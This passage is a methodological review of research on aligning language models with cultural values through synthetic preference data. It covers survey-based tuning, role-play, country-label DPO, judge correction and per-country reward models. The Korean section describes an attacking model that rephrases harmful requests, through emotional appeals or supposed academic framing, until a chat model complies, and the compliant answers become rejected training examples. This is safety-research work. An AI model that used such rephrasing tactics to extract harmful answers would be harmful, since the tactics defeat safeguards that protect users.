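Strong models mostly give secular, self-expressive answers in English, but they can give other kinds when asked, so developers can try to correct a generator by telling it whose values to express. The simplest method is cultural prompting, which names a culture in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's message. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that this is simple and cheap enough for companies building products on someone else's model. Other researchers give the generator survey answers, have it play members of a community, or write down norms for it to follow, and then train a student model on its output.

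Most of these methods move the student model in the intended direction on at least one test, but it is much harder to show that the model now answers as people in the community would.

### Survey answers with reworded questions

For *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The 50 covered subjects such as religion, migration and security, and each had one answer for each of nine cultures. For Arabic culture, they averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq. Fifty examples are too few to train on, so they had GPT-4 reword each question several times and kept the answer the same. The Arabic model learned to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, while the English model, based on answers from the United States, learned to disagree.

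GPT-4 supplied only the wording of the questions, so its own opinions did not determine the answers. Its rewording could still change a question's meaning. An automatic filter was meant to remove such versions, but one of the paper's examples of a successful rewording turns the goal of making one's parents proud into "bring vanity to my parents".

Tuning each model cost about $6. The tuned versions of GPT-3.5 scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5 itself and about as high as GPT-4. However, nearly all of the tests involved classifying texts, for example as hate speech, spam or offensive language. Such tests can measure some cultural knowledge, because people in different cultures take offence at different things, but a model that recognises an insult in Arabic may still give advice that few Jordanians would want. The tuned models were also trained on only one answer to each question,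 so their training data did not show how much the respondents had disagreed.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey alone can also make models adapted to different cultures more alike and interfere with their factual knowledge. Adding short scenarios about local norms made the models more distinct.

### Role-play between simulated people

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to imitate how people learn values by watching and talking to others. GPT-4 first adapted descriptions of social situations to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. For example, a meeting in a London bar might move to a teahouse in Suzhou, or a character called Anthony might become Kenji. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the characters, each with a private goal. Their instructions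 described the culture using the Inglehart–Welzel map and a similar framework by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

GPT-4 discarded badly written conversations, and a model labelled the intention behind each turn. For example, one label was that a speaker was being humble because Chinese culture expects humility toward someone older or of higher status. The researchers trained seven smaller models on both the conversations and the labels.

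They tested the student models on 44 World Values Survey questions per country. For each country, they took the age, occupation and other details of 1,000 real respondents and told the model to answer as each of those people. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the real ones, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most. Its average divergence from the survey fell from 0.601 to 0.511, and it gave the same answer as the real respondent 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. Five other models also moved closer to the survey, one of them by only 0.005. Qwen2.5 7B, which started out closest, moved slightly away when tested in English but improved when tested in the countries' own languages.

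Some of this gain had nothing to do with culture. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics instead, its divergence fell to 0.582, an improvement about a fifth as large as the one from role-play. The rest of the gain is better evidence that the content of the role-play mattered. But the Inglehart–Welzel map is based largely on World Values Survey data, so the role-play instructions contained a rough summary of the survey later used as the test.

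Nobody from the five countries took part in the conversations, which the researchers warn may contain stereotypes and caricatures. A student model that learns a caricature could still match a survey better, if the caricature moves its answers closer to the survey's. The researchers also generated all the conversations in English and left low-resource cultures to future work.

### Korean law and norms as instructions

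Jung and Kim (2026), in *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, produced full preference pairs and drew the cultural content from a written policy. For each of twelve kinds of harm, the policy gives a principle based on Korean law or social norms, criteria for when it applies, and a strategy for answering. If a user wants to fabricate a resident registration number, for example, the model should refuse, cite the Resident Registration Act, and suggest a lawful way to verify one's identity in Korea.

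An attacking model rephrased harmful requests in ways that Korean users might try, such as an emotional appeal or a supposed academic question, until a Korean chat model gave a harmful answer, which became the rejected answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 then each wrote a safe answer that followed the policy, and a judge chose the best one. The same three models checked each finished example, and Jung and Kim kept it only if all three approved. This produced 10,000 examples.

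In one example, a user wants to stir up anger against progressive teachers in a local "mom café", an online community for Korean mothers. The rejected answer gives tactics for inflaming opinion. The chosen answer declines, then explains how a parent who suspects political bias can raise it with the class teacher, the school's management and finally the district education office. It also mentions teachers' legal duty of political neutrality, and a refusal translated from English would contain none of these details.

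Jung and Kim trained six open models on the examples with DPO. On Korset, a Korean safety test, the average share of safe answers rose from 75.5% to 82.1%. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 16.6 points, while Gemma 3 4B improved by less than one point. Scores on a Korean test of social bias rose by 1.6 points on average, almost entirely because of two models, and general abilities hardly changed.

According to the conference version of *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, the categories of harm came from an earlier project, CAGE, which also generated Korset. The test therefore covers much the same kinds of harm as the training data. The student models were also not compared with a model trained on ordinary safe answers to the same requests. Since every rejected answer was harmful and every chosen one was safe, the students may have improved mainly by learning to refuse, with the Korean details adding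 little to the score.

A safety test also can't show whether Koreans agree with the answers. Jung and Kim used feedback from Koreans to refine the instructions for the three judges, but left culturally ambiguous examples for people to review later. One possible check is *KorNAT* (2024), a benchmark based on a survey of 6,174 Koreans that measures how well a model reflects national opinion, but Jung and Kim don't report results for it.

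### One set of answers for sixteen countries

*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) defines its cultural input explicitly, using country scores from the Global Preferences Survey. The survey measures six traits: trust, willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment). A country's score for a trait is positive if its average is above the world average and negative if it is below.

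Language models wrote 658 scenarios, each about one trait, with two possible answers. Answer A was meant to show more of the trait and answer B less. In one scenario, a student who once received free tutoring from a classmate must decide how to help that classmate check a project before a deadline. In answer A, the student sets aside the evening to review it carefully. In answer B, the student offers a quick look the next morning. The rule for labelling the pair is

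chosen answer = A if z ≥ 0, and B if z < 0

where z is the country's score on the trait in question. Argentina scores +0.16 on positive reciprocity, so its chosen answer is A. No Argentine took part in the decision, and Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues say explicitly that the label does not describe an observed Argentine choice.

All the countries share the same scenarios and answers, and only the labels change. The United States scores above zero on all six traits, so its chosen answer is A in all 658 pairs. Mexico scores below zero on all six, so its labels are the exact opposite. Countries whose scores have the same signs get identical labels. Mexico matches Russia in this way, Indonesia matches Egypt, and Greece matches India, so the sixteen countries in the study have only thirteen different sets of labels.

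The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each country using DPO (β = 0.1) on 526 of the pairs. On the other 132 pairs, the models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one 82% of the time, so they had largely learned the labels.

The next test used 23 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether most people can be trusted. The prompt did not name a country. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, turned these into a score for each trait, and compared the resulting ranking of countries with the rankings in both surveys.

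| Trait | Correlation with the Global Preferences Survey | Correlation with people's answers in the World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Risk taking | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Altruism | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The training signal for trust clearly carried over to new questions, where all seven countries with positive trust scores ranked above all nine with negative ones. Sixteen countries are too few to measure agreement with people precisely. The agreement figure for trust is 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

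### Learning the label and reproducing the people

The correlation of 0.74 shows that the models retained the sign of each country's trust score, but it isn't evidence that they retained anything more. Suppose a model puts the nine low-trust countries in the bottom nine places and the seven high-trust ones in the top seven, but orders the countries at random within each group. The expected rank correlation is then

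(9 × 3.5² + 7 × 4.5²) / 340 = 252 / 340 = 0.74

Here 3.5 and 4.5 are the distances of the two groups' average ranks from the overall average of 8.5, and 340 is the total squared distance of all sixteen ranks from that average. The observed correlation equals the calculated value, as expected from the labelling rule. The rule discards the size of each score, so a country barely above the world average gets the same labels as one far above it.

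The rule also treats a comparison between countries as if it were a choice between answers. Suppose 80% of people worldwide would review the classmate's project carefully, but only 75% in one country would. That country scores below average on returning favours, so every pair on this trait marks the less grateful answer as chosen, although three quarters of its people would pick the other one. Mexico averages lower than the United States on six traits, but Mexicans and Americans would not necessarily disagree in all 658 situations. The labels also contain no disagreement within each country.

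The two surveys don't measure quite the same thing either. The nine trust questions cover strangers and neighbours but also churches and parliament, and someone may trust their neighbours but not parliament. People's own answers to these questions had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Global Preferences Survey across the sixteen countries, and 0.35 across a larger group of 42. A model could therefore reproduce the first survey perfectly and still predict the second poorly.

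The researchers also measured how far the models' answers were from people's by adding up the differences between the two sets of percentages and halving the total. A distance of 0 means the percentages are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Model and prompt | Correlation with trust in the Global Preferences Survey | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, no country named | – | 0.462 |
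| Original Llama, country named | −0.07 | 0.369 |
| Country's own model, no country named | 0.74 | 0.487 |
| Country's own model, country named | 0.67 | 0.401 |

The models that best reproduced the trust ranking gave answers furthest from people's, while simply naming the country in the prompt brought the answers closest. The comparison is rough, because the team could not confirm that all runs used the same version of the model. It still shows that a developer could choose opposite methods depending on which measure they want to improve.

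Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues propose using the models to try out draft survey questions before asking people, not as substitutes for a population, and say that this use also needs testing. Their study is relevant to synthetic preference data because it separates successful training from accurate representation of a culture, which are easy to confuse. If a developer labels pairs according to a description of a culture and the student learns the labels, the training has worked, but only members of the culture can settle whether the description was right and whether the pairs expressed it properly.

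### Simulated members compared with real ones

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of human evidence needed for such a check. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, with at least 150 from each. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about values. They also chose realistic questions on which they thought their culture had distinctive views, ranked the values that mattered for each, and wrote an answer. They did all this twice, once for their personal views and once for what they believed their community expects. The dataset includes more than 6,000 answered questions.

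The researchers then had language models answer as members of each culture. They tested recent general models such as GPT-5.5, models built in the region, and models fine-tuned on cultural data, including CultureLLM's data and the native ratings in CARE. Some prompts named only the culture, and others added details such as a participant's age and gender.

Role-play brought the questionnaire answers closer to those of the real participants, but a random subset of the participants matched the full group better than any simulation did. This comparison favours the human subset because its members also belong to the full group, so the exact size of the gap means little and the patterns in the errors are more informative.

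When the models simulated people with different demographic profiles, their answers varied less than those of the corresponding groups of real people. The settings may have contributed to this, because the researchers generated one answer per profile and allowed little randomness. On one questionnaire, the average difference between real demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A simulation that represents a typical Korean well can therefore miss differences among Koreans that are almost as large as those between Korea and its neighbours.

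The simulations also generally matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than those from smaller groups, such as Eurasians. A developer who generates preference pairs this way would unintentionally give the better-matched groups more influence. Everyone in the human sample had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which may make its older members less typical of their age group.

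In nearly all the cultures, the simulations also resembled what participants thought their community expected more than what they personally valued. Yao and colleagues suggest that models reproduce widely visible cultural narratives more easily than people's own priorities. This matters for chat models because a user asking for advice may want to depart from a norm. The test questions in *Whose Norms?* (2026) each have one option that follows a country's norm and another that follows a plausible personal preference against it. A preference dataset that always marks the option that follows the norm as chosen would train a student model to favor that norm regardless of what the user prefers.

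### Values in a questionnaire and in a situation

Most of these methods use surveys as a source or a test, which assumes that people's general values predict what they want in particular cases. Yao and colleagues tested this assumption by using each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

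Priorities depend on the subject. In questions about law and rights, participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction (choosing for oneself). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction more than three times the weight of conformity. A single profile with a fixed weight for each value cannot fit both cases.

The 53% figure probably understates the connection somewhat. GPT-5.4 assigned each value that participants named to one of the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would make the predictions look worse. The participants had also picked questions on which reasonable people could disagree, and answers to those are the hardest to predict. Still, these are the questions developers need help with. A survey may show that most people in a country consider religion important, but it doesn't establish whether they would want a chat model to offer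 religious comfort to a grieving stranger.

The way researchers test a model can hide this problem. In the study by Yao and colleagues, role-play improved the models' questionnaire answers but did not consistently improve the match on open-ended questions. Lee, Yi and colleagues argue in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge of a culture's values rather than the values it expresses. For example, a model may correctly report what most Japanese respondents say about filial duty but not reflect those views when a user asks whether to move away from an elderly parent.

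### Why a preferred answer does not reveal a value

Developers could ask local people to choose between answers instead of using surveys, but preference pairs don't record the reasons for the choices. Yao and colleagues examined these reasons using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated answers from chat models and explained their choices. Although they looked only at conversations about values or controversial subjects, just 11.4% of the explanations mentioned values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual accuracy and 17.4% for fluency.

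People did not mention values most often when the two answers differed most in the values they expressed. The researchers divided the pairs into four equal groups by this difference. From the most similar pairs to the most different, the share of explanations that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. People don't always state or even know their reasons, and a model classified the explanations, so values may have influenced more choices than these figures suggest, but a developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which.

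Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. In one case, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accuracy, and the second with public safety and social order. These reasons could lead to opposite answers if the question were whether the state should suppress an accurate report that might cause panic. A student model trained only on the original choice would have no basis for predicting the difference.

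Re3Culture therefore records the ranked values alongside each answer. An AI judge found 95.3% of the answers consistent with the values their writers had chosen. When the researchers swapped each writer's two most important values, the figure fell only to 84.5%. The ranking evidently contains some information, but most answers did not show which value their writer had ranked first, so developers who want to know have to ask the writers.

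### The case for telling a model whose values to express

Despite these results, conditioning on a culture usually brings a model's questionnaire answers closer to people's. Naming a country reduced the distance between Llama's answers and people's by about a fifth in the study with sixteen countries, and role-play training brought most of the students in the study by Liu and colleagues closer to survey respondents. Some of the correlations between countries were also respectable, including one of 0.70 between people's answers on satisfaction with household finances and those of the original Llama model with a country prompt. A generator with some information about the local culture may well be an improvement on a translated English dataset.

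The strongest reason to use synthetic cultural data is that human data can be hard to get. Data collection for Re3Culture cost between $15 and $28.50 per participant-hour, including recruiting companies' fees. At three hours each, 150 participants would cost about $6,800 in China and $12,800 in Japan. As with preference labels, finding people can be harder than paying them. Re3Culture used recruiting companies because Prolific, a common source of participants for academic studies, had only dozens of people available in China and Singapore. A team working on a language with a few thousand speakers may find no recruiter at all.

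The information needed for conditioning is often missing in the same places. International surveys mostly report results by country, while many low-resource languages belong to minorities or regions. If a developer applied the rule from the study of sixteen countries to Bashkir, the model would get Russia's labels, which are the same as Mexico's. Javanese and Sundanese would both get Indonesia's labels, which are the same as Egypt's. Role-play doesn't need a survey, but it depends on what the generator has already learned about the community. Li and colleagues argue that prompting is least effective for cultures with little data, and the studies of role-play described here did not test such cultures.

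A written policy like the Korean one doesn't require a survey or much prior knowledge in the generator. It does require people who know the local norms well enough to write them down, and laws and official norms may differ from what many members of a community want. But speakers can read the policy and ask the developer to change rules they disagree with, which they can't do with assumptions a generator learned from its training data.

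## Ways to combine local judgment with synthetic data

A team that cannot collect thousands of labels from native speakers may still be able to collect a few hundred, or to ask people which rules a model should follow. Several methods apply this small amount of local judgment to a large synthetic dataset. They differ in how much they rely on a model to interpret that judgment, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from English.

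### Principles that residents approve

Apertus, an open chat model from Swiss universities, learned from a written charter how to handle contested questions. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) sets out the charter's 11 articles, which draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Article 10, for instance, requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the model's answers support people in making their own decisions.

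The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and said how far a chatbot should follow it. Of those who took a side, 93 to 99% agreed with each article. This is good evidence that residents don't object to the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules are distinctively Swiss, because people in most countries would probably agree that a chatbot should use verified facts, be courteous and prevent harm. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important, and the one on collective decision-making, which has more to do with Swiss political tradition, among the least.

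The charter applied only to controversial prompts. Qwen3-32B classified the prompts in a general collection, and the team combined those it marked as controversial with prompts from two other datasets, for a total of 72,698. An ordinary reward model scored the answers to the 380,537 uncontroversial prompts. Qwen3-32B's classifications matched human labels 73% of the time in a check of 800. Answers to any controversial prompt that it missed would have been scored without the charter.

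Five models answered the controversial prompts, often in the role of a randomly chosen persona, and the student model wrote ten more answers. The personas may have produced a wider range of values than ordinary sampling, which rarely yields traditional answers. Qwen3-32B then used the full charter to score each answer from 1 to 9, and ranked the five highest-scoring answers by comparing them in pairs.

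The team trained the student on these scores with a method called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO). It replaces each score with a rank:

R(x, y) = share of the student's own ten answers to prompt x that score no higher than answer y

If an answer scores 7 and eight of the student's ten answers score 7 or less, R is 0.8. Using ranks solves the problem of Z(x), the sum over every possible text that DPO has to cancel out. The ranks of the student's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt and equals β(exp(1/β) − 1). Training can then minimise

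(R(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)))²

for one answer at a time, without pairing it with another. In the team's tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well with the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better with the 70-billion one. As in the Norwegian experiment, a judge that is too generous to every answer does no harm, but one that always ranks secular answers above religious ones still passes on that preference.

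To test the judge on answers whose ranking was known, the team had Qwen3-32B take a good answer and make it worse in steps, adding a new fault each time, such as a wrong date, a contradiction or spelling mistakes. They compared the judge's scores with the number of steps and found that judging answers in pairs worked slightly better than scoring them one at a time. But the instructions asked for faults that were "hard to miss", and for lower quality rather than different content. As with the deliberately bad Irish answers, a judge could do well by noticing errors, without applying the charter. Qwen3-32B was also the judge, so it was scoring bad answers it had written, and it later judged some of its own candidate answers.

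The charter leaves the judge a lot to decide. Both replies to the grieving user could be courteous, accurate and respectful of the user's choices, so any difference in their scores would come mainly from what Qwen3-32B had learned elsewhere. Under Article 5, the model should handle conflicts between values openly, but that doesn't determine which value should take priority. The residents' approval covered the articles but not the judge's interpretation of them. A more direct test would be to have residents choose between answers to contested questions, then compare their choices with the judge's.

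National approval is also weak evidence of minorities' views. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers, and a random sample of this size would include about one of them. The team taught Apertus Romansh with about 47,000 examples, nearly all of them word lists, translations and exercises in telling written varieties apart. They tested its Romansh on translation, where it did better than Llama 3.3 70B, and on questions about Switzerland. The larger Apertus model scored 38.6 BLEU when translating from the Vallader variety into German but only 12.2 in the other direction. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the model reads Romansh better than it writes it. Neither test measures whether the model's Romansh answers follow the charter, or whether Romansh speakers would agree with those answers.

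### Extending a few hundred labels to many pairs

Instead of describing their preferences in rules, local people can label a small set of pairs, from which a simple classifier learns to label the rest. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, did this with at most 500 labelled pairs. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They took these from layers just past the middle of the model, at the last token of each answer. Then they trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones:

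f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the logistic function. The probe scored both answers in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen, and ordinary preference tuning followed.

The researchers compared the probe with asking a model which answer is better. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which records human choices, and UltraFeedback and Nectar, which GPT-4 labelled.

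| Source of the new labels | Agreement with HH-RLHF | Agreement with UltraFeedback | Agreement with Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on small models | 58–62% | 60–63% | 75–80% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B as judge | 49.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 47.2% | 71.2% | 89.9% |

The larger judge did well on labels from GPT-4 but no better than chance on labels from people. Human annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time on the human-labeled set, so the probe's accuracy there is not as poor as it looks.

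Training on the probe's labels helped when human labels were scarce, but it worked less well than training on the same number of original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on 500 human labels with DPO on 50,000 labels from a probe that had itself been trained on 500 human labels. An AI judge preferred the model trained on the probe's labels for four of five starting models. Qwen 3 14B had the clearest gain, with 47.0% wins and 28.6% losses. The judge still preferred the probe-based version for four models when direct DPO used 1,000 human labels, but for none when it used 2,500. In this experiment, direct DPO therefore needed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to match the probe's 500. When the comparison was with DPO on 50,000 original labels, four human annotators preferred the model trained on the original labels in 61 to 65% of comparisons and the one trained on the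 probe's labels in about 21%.

The paper's most striking results use IPO, a variant of DPO that copes better with wrong labels. With IPO, models trained on the probe's labels often beat models trained on 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback and Nectar, they lost to models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons, so good labels probably don't explain IPO's success. The DPO results are more convincing because the probe beat random labels in 13 of 15 cases.

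Galatolo and Beloucif also found a possible reason why existing chat models make poor judges for some communities. On standard English datasets, preference tuning moved the activations of chosen and rejected answers up to 40% further apart. They also tested PRISM, a dataset of chat model ratings from people in many countries, grouping participants by age and location. Pretrained models separated the answers these groups chose from those they rejected, but the tuned versions separated them much less or not at all. Training a model on mainstream preferences may therefore erase information about other people's preferences, which is a reason to build the probe on a model without preference tuning. The evidence is mainly the distance between the average positions of chosen and rejected answers, so it doesn't establish how many more mistakes a tuned judge would make.

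In a test closer to the low-resource case, the probe was trained on 500 choices by PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa, then used to label about 27,000 pairs. One model was trained on the probe's labels and a comparison model on all the labels available from that group. In six of eight settings, the first model wrote answers more similar to the ones the group had preferred. Similarity was measured automatically, and nobody from the group judged the new answers.

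A probe can extend only the preferences its labels contain. In PRISM, 11.4% of people's explanations mentioned values. If native speakers made 500 choices between answers for similar reasons, only about 57 would involve values, and the probe would mostly learn what makes an answer helpful or accurate. A team interested in values would have to pick pairs that differ in values but are otherwise about equally good. The choice of annotators also matters more than usual, because the probe would apply the views of a few students to the whole dataset.

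### Correcting an average

A team can also keep the judge's labels unchanged and use a small human sample to correct the totals. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) applied this idea to surveys that language models answered in place of people.

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs in which answer A offers religious comfort and answer B secular comfort. The judge favours A in 40% of them. Native speakers label 300 pairs picked at random and favour A in 68%, while the judge favours A in only 42% of the same 300. The judge is therefore 26 points too low where the two can be compared, and the corrected estimate for the whole set is

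40% + (68% − 42%) = 66%

We can also write the sum as 68% + (40% − 42%), which makes the judge's contribution clearer. The speakers' own figure is 68%. The judge favours A slightly less often in the full set than in the 300 pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many pairs where A is attractive. Krsteski and colleagues multiply this adjustment by a weight, λ, estimated from the data:

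estimate = 68% + λ · (40% − 42%)

With λ at 0 the team ignores the judge, and with λ at 1 it gets the 66% above.

Whether the judge adds anything depends on how often it disagrees with people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance when λ is 1, which we can write as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − (θ − p)²)/m

Here p is the share of pairs in which the judge picks A, θ is the share in which speakers pick A, and d is the share on which they disagree. There are n pairs with only the judge's label, about 10,000 in the example, and m pairs that speakers labelled, here 300. In the best case, the judge errs only by picking B where speakers pick A, so d is 0.26. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 5.1 points, hardly better than the 5.3 points from the 300 human labels alone. If the judge also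 picks A where speakers pick B in 5% of pairs, d rises to 0.36 and the margin to 6.2 points, so the team would have done better to use only the human labels. In the best case, setting λ to about 0.55 would reduce the margin to 4.4 points.

Krsteski and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used three questions from American surveys, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human responses to each. Without correction, estimates from the methods they tried were off by 35 to 86% on average. Correction with a tuned weight cut this error to between 3 and 5%. With the weight λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human responses alone. With a tuned weight, they were more precise, but the average gain was equivalent to adding only 1 to 7% more respondents. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly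 from the human responses, though a more accurate judge would save more human work.

The correction applies to the average, not the individual labels. In the invented example, the judge's file still marks A as chosen in 4,000 pairs, although the corrected estimate is 6,600. The calculation doesn't show which labels to change, so DPO on the file would still teach the same preference for secular comfort. The team does gain a measurement of the judge's systematic error, which more AI labels would not remove. The team can then leave pairs of this kind out of training or have people label them.

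Correcting the overall average can also make the figures for a subgroup less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven subgroups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A team that needs reliable figures for several dialects or religious groups would have to check each group's figures separately.

The method also works for testing the finished model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected AI votes gave biased win rates on Chatbot Arena data and could change the ranking of models, while correction brought the bias close to zero. The human-labelled pairs have to be a random sample, since a team that labels only the hardest pairs will overestimate the judge's error. With very few labels, correction can do worse than using the human labels alone, and *How to Run Statistics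 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15.

Labels used for training cannot also be used for correction, so a team has to divide them. With 1,000 human responses to the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 for correction.

### A reward model for each country

A single corrected average still represents a community as having one preference. An alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, so a developer can choose whose preferences to apply. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) does this for seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. Its method, SCPO, starts with an existing "global" reward model and uses it to decide which local choices to learn from.

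It first drops most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the local annotator, since they contain little that is specific to the country. Between a third and a half of the data remains. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β), 1)

Here r is the global model's reward and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.90 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.1 higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if it scores the rejected answer 3 higher. Oh and colleagues reason that strong disagreements with the global model are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

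They tested the results on all of a country's held-out choices and separately on the choices that went against the global model. The table gives averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from OpenAssistant.

| Training | Accuracy on all local choices | Accuracy on choices against the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All local pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
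| Filtered pairs, no weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO was slightly more accurate than ordinary training and needed less data, but where a country's annotators disagreed with the global model, it matched their choice only 29% of the time. Training on the disagreements without weights raised this to 63%, but the model then got many choices wrong on which everyone agrees. With a stronger reward model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO scored only 0.15 points higher than ordinary training.

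SCPO's weighting is its weak point for capturing local values. If most speakers in a community want religious comfort and the global model strongly prefers secular comfort, SCPO treats the pairs on which they disagree as the least trustworthy. Strong disagreement may come from an annotator's mistake, but it may also show where the community differs most clearly from the global model. Having several local annotators label the same pair would help distinguish the two, because mistakes are less likely than shared values to repeat across annotators.

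SCPO also used only English data, even for Chile and Mexico. It treated each country as one group, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge can hide the views of minorities within a country.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Even a reward model for a small community will discard disagreement if people have to pick one best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let Malaysians accept as many answers as they liked. They give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, including Sabah and Sarawak, can be a reasonable answer, depending on which history a person has in mind.

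In one study, researchers turned topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts and had three models answer each one. Twenty participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds rated the answers as acceptable or not and explained why. Three people rated the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one answer that most raters accepted.

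That percentage reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't by itself show that the answers represented different local perspectives. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at this rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

The raters' written explanations are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it took both seriously and offered realistic options. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, raters accepted both a practical answer and one that discussed the language's place in national identity. A preference pair made from either prompt would teach the student model to avoid an answer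 that most raters found acceptable, and at a low β, DPO could nearly eliminate that answer.

With so few participants, the study can't show how common such cases are in Malaysia. But it suggests an inexpensive change to annotation, asking people whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. A developer could then pair only accepted answers with unaccepted ones, leaving out pairs where people accept both. The student would learn what to avoid without losing acceptable alternatives, though it would offer them no more often than before tuning.

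### Dividing one week of native speakers' time

A team with only 40 hours of native speakers' time in total could reasonably use most of it to check the judge model and test the result, leaving most of the labelling to models. Nobody appears to have tested how best to divide so little time, so this suggestion is inferred from studies with other aims.

| Task | Hours | People | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
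| Choosing prompts and reading sample answers | 8 | 4 | Perhaps 100 prompts on subjects that matter locally |
| Checking the judge's labels | 16 | 8 | 160 to 240 pairs, plus 10 that all eight people label |
| Testing the trained model | 16 | 8 | 240 to 320 comparisons |

The numbers of outputs for checking and testing are based on the Norwegian annotators' pace of 3 to 4 minutes per comparison. Twenty people working two hours each would represent a community better than one person working all week, though finding twenty may be impossible for a very small language.

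Prompts come first because training has little effect on subjects the data don't cover. The four people choosing them would write questions about family, faith, money and similar matters, then read the generator's replies. If every answer to a question about grief is secular, they can ask for answers that express other values before anyone starts choosing between answers. They could also write a few rules for the judge that other speakers of the language can read and dispute.

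The next eight people would label a random sample of pairs without seeing the judge's choices, and mark whether each answer is acceptable. The team would reserve about half of the sample for pairs that differ in values, because a judge can do well overall and still get those wrong. About 80 such pairs are enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small one. The ten pairs that everyone labels would take another four to five hours and give a rough idea of how much the speakers disagree.

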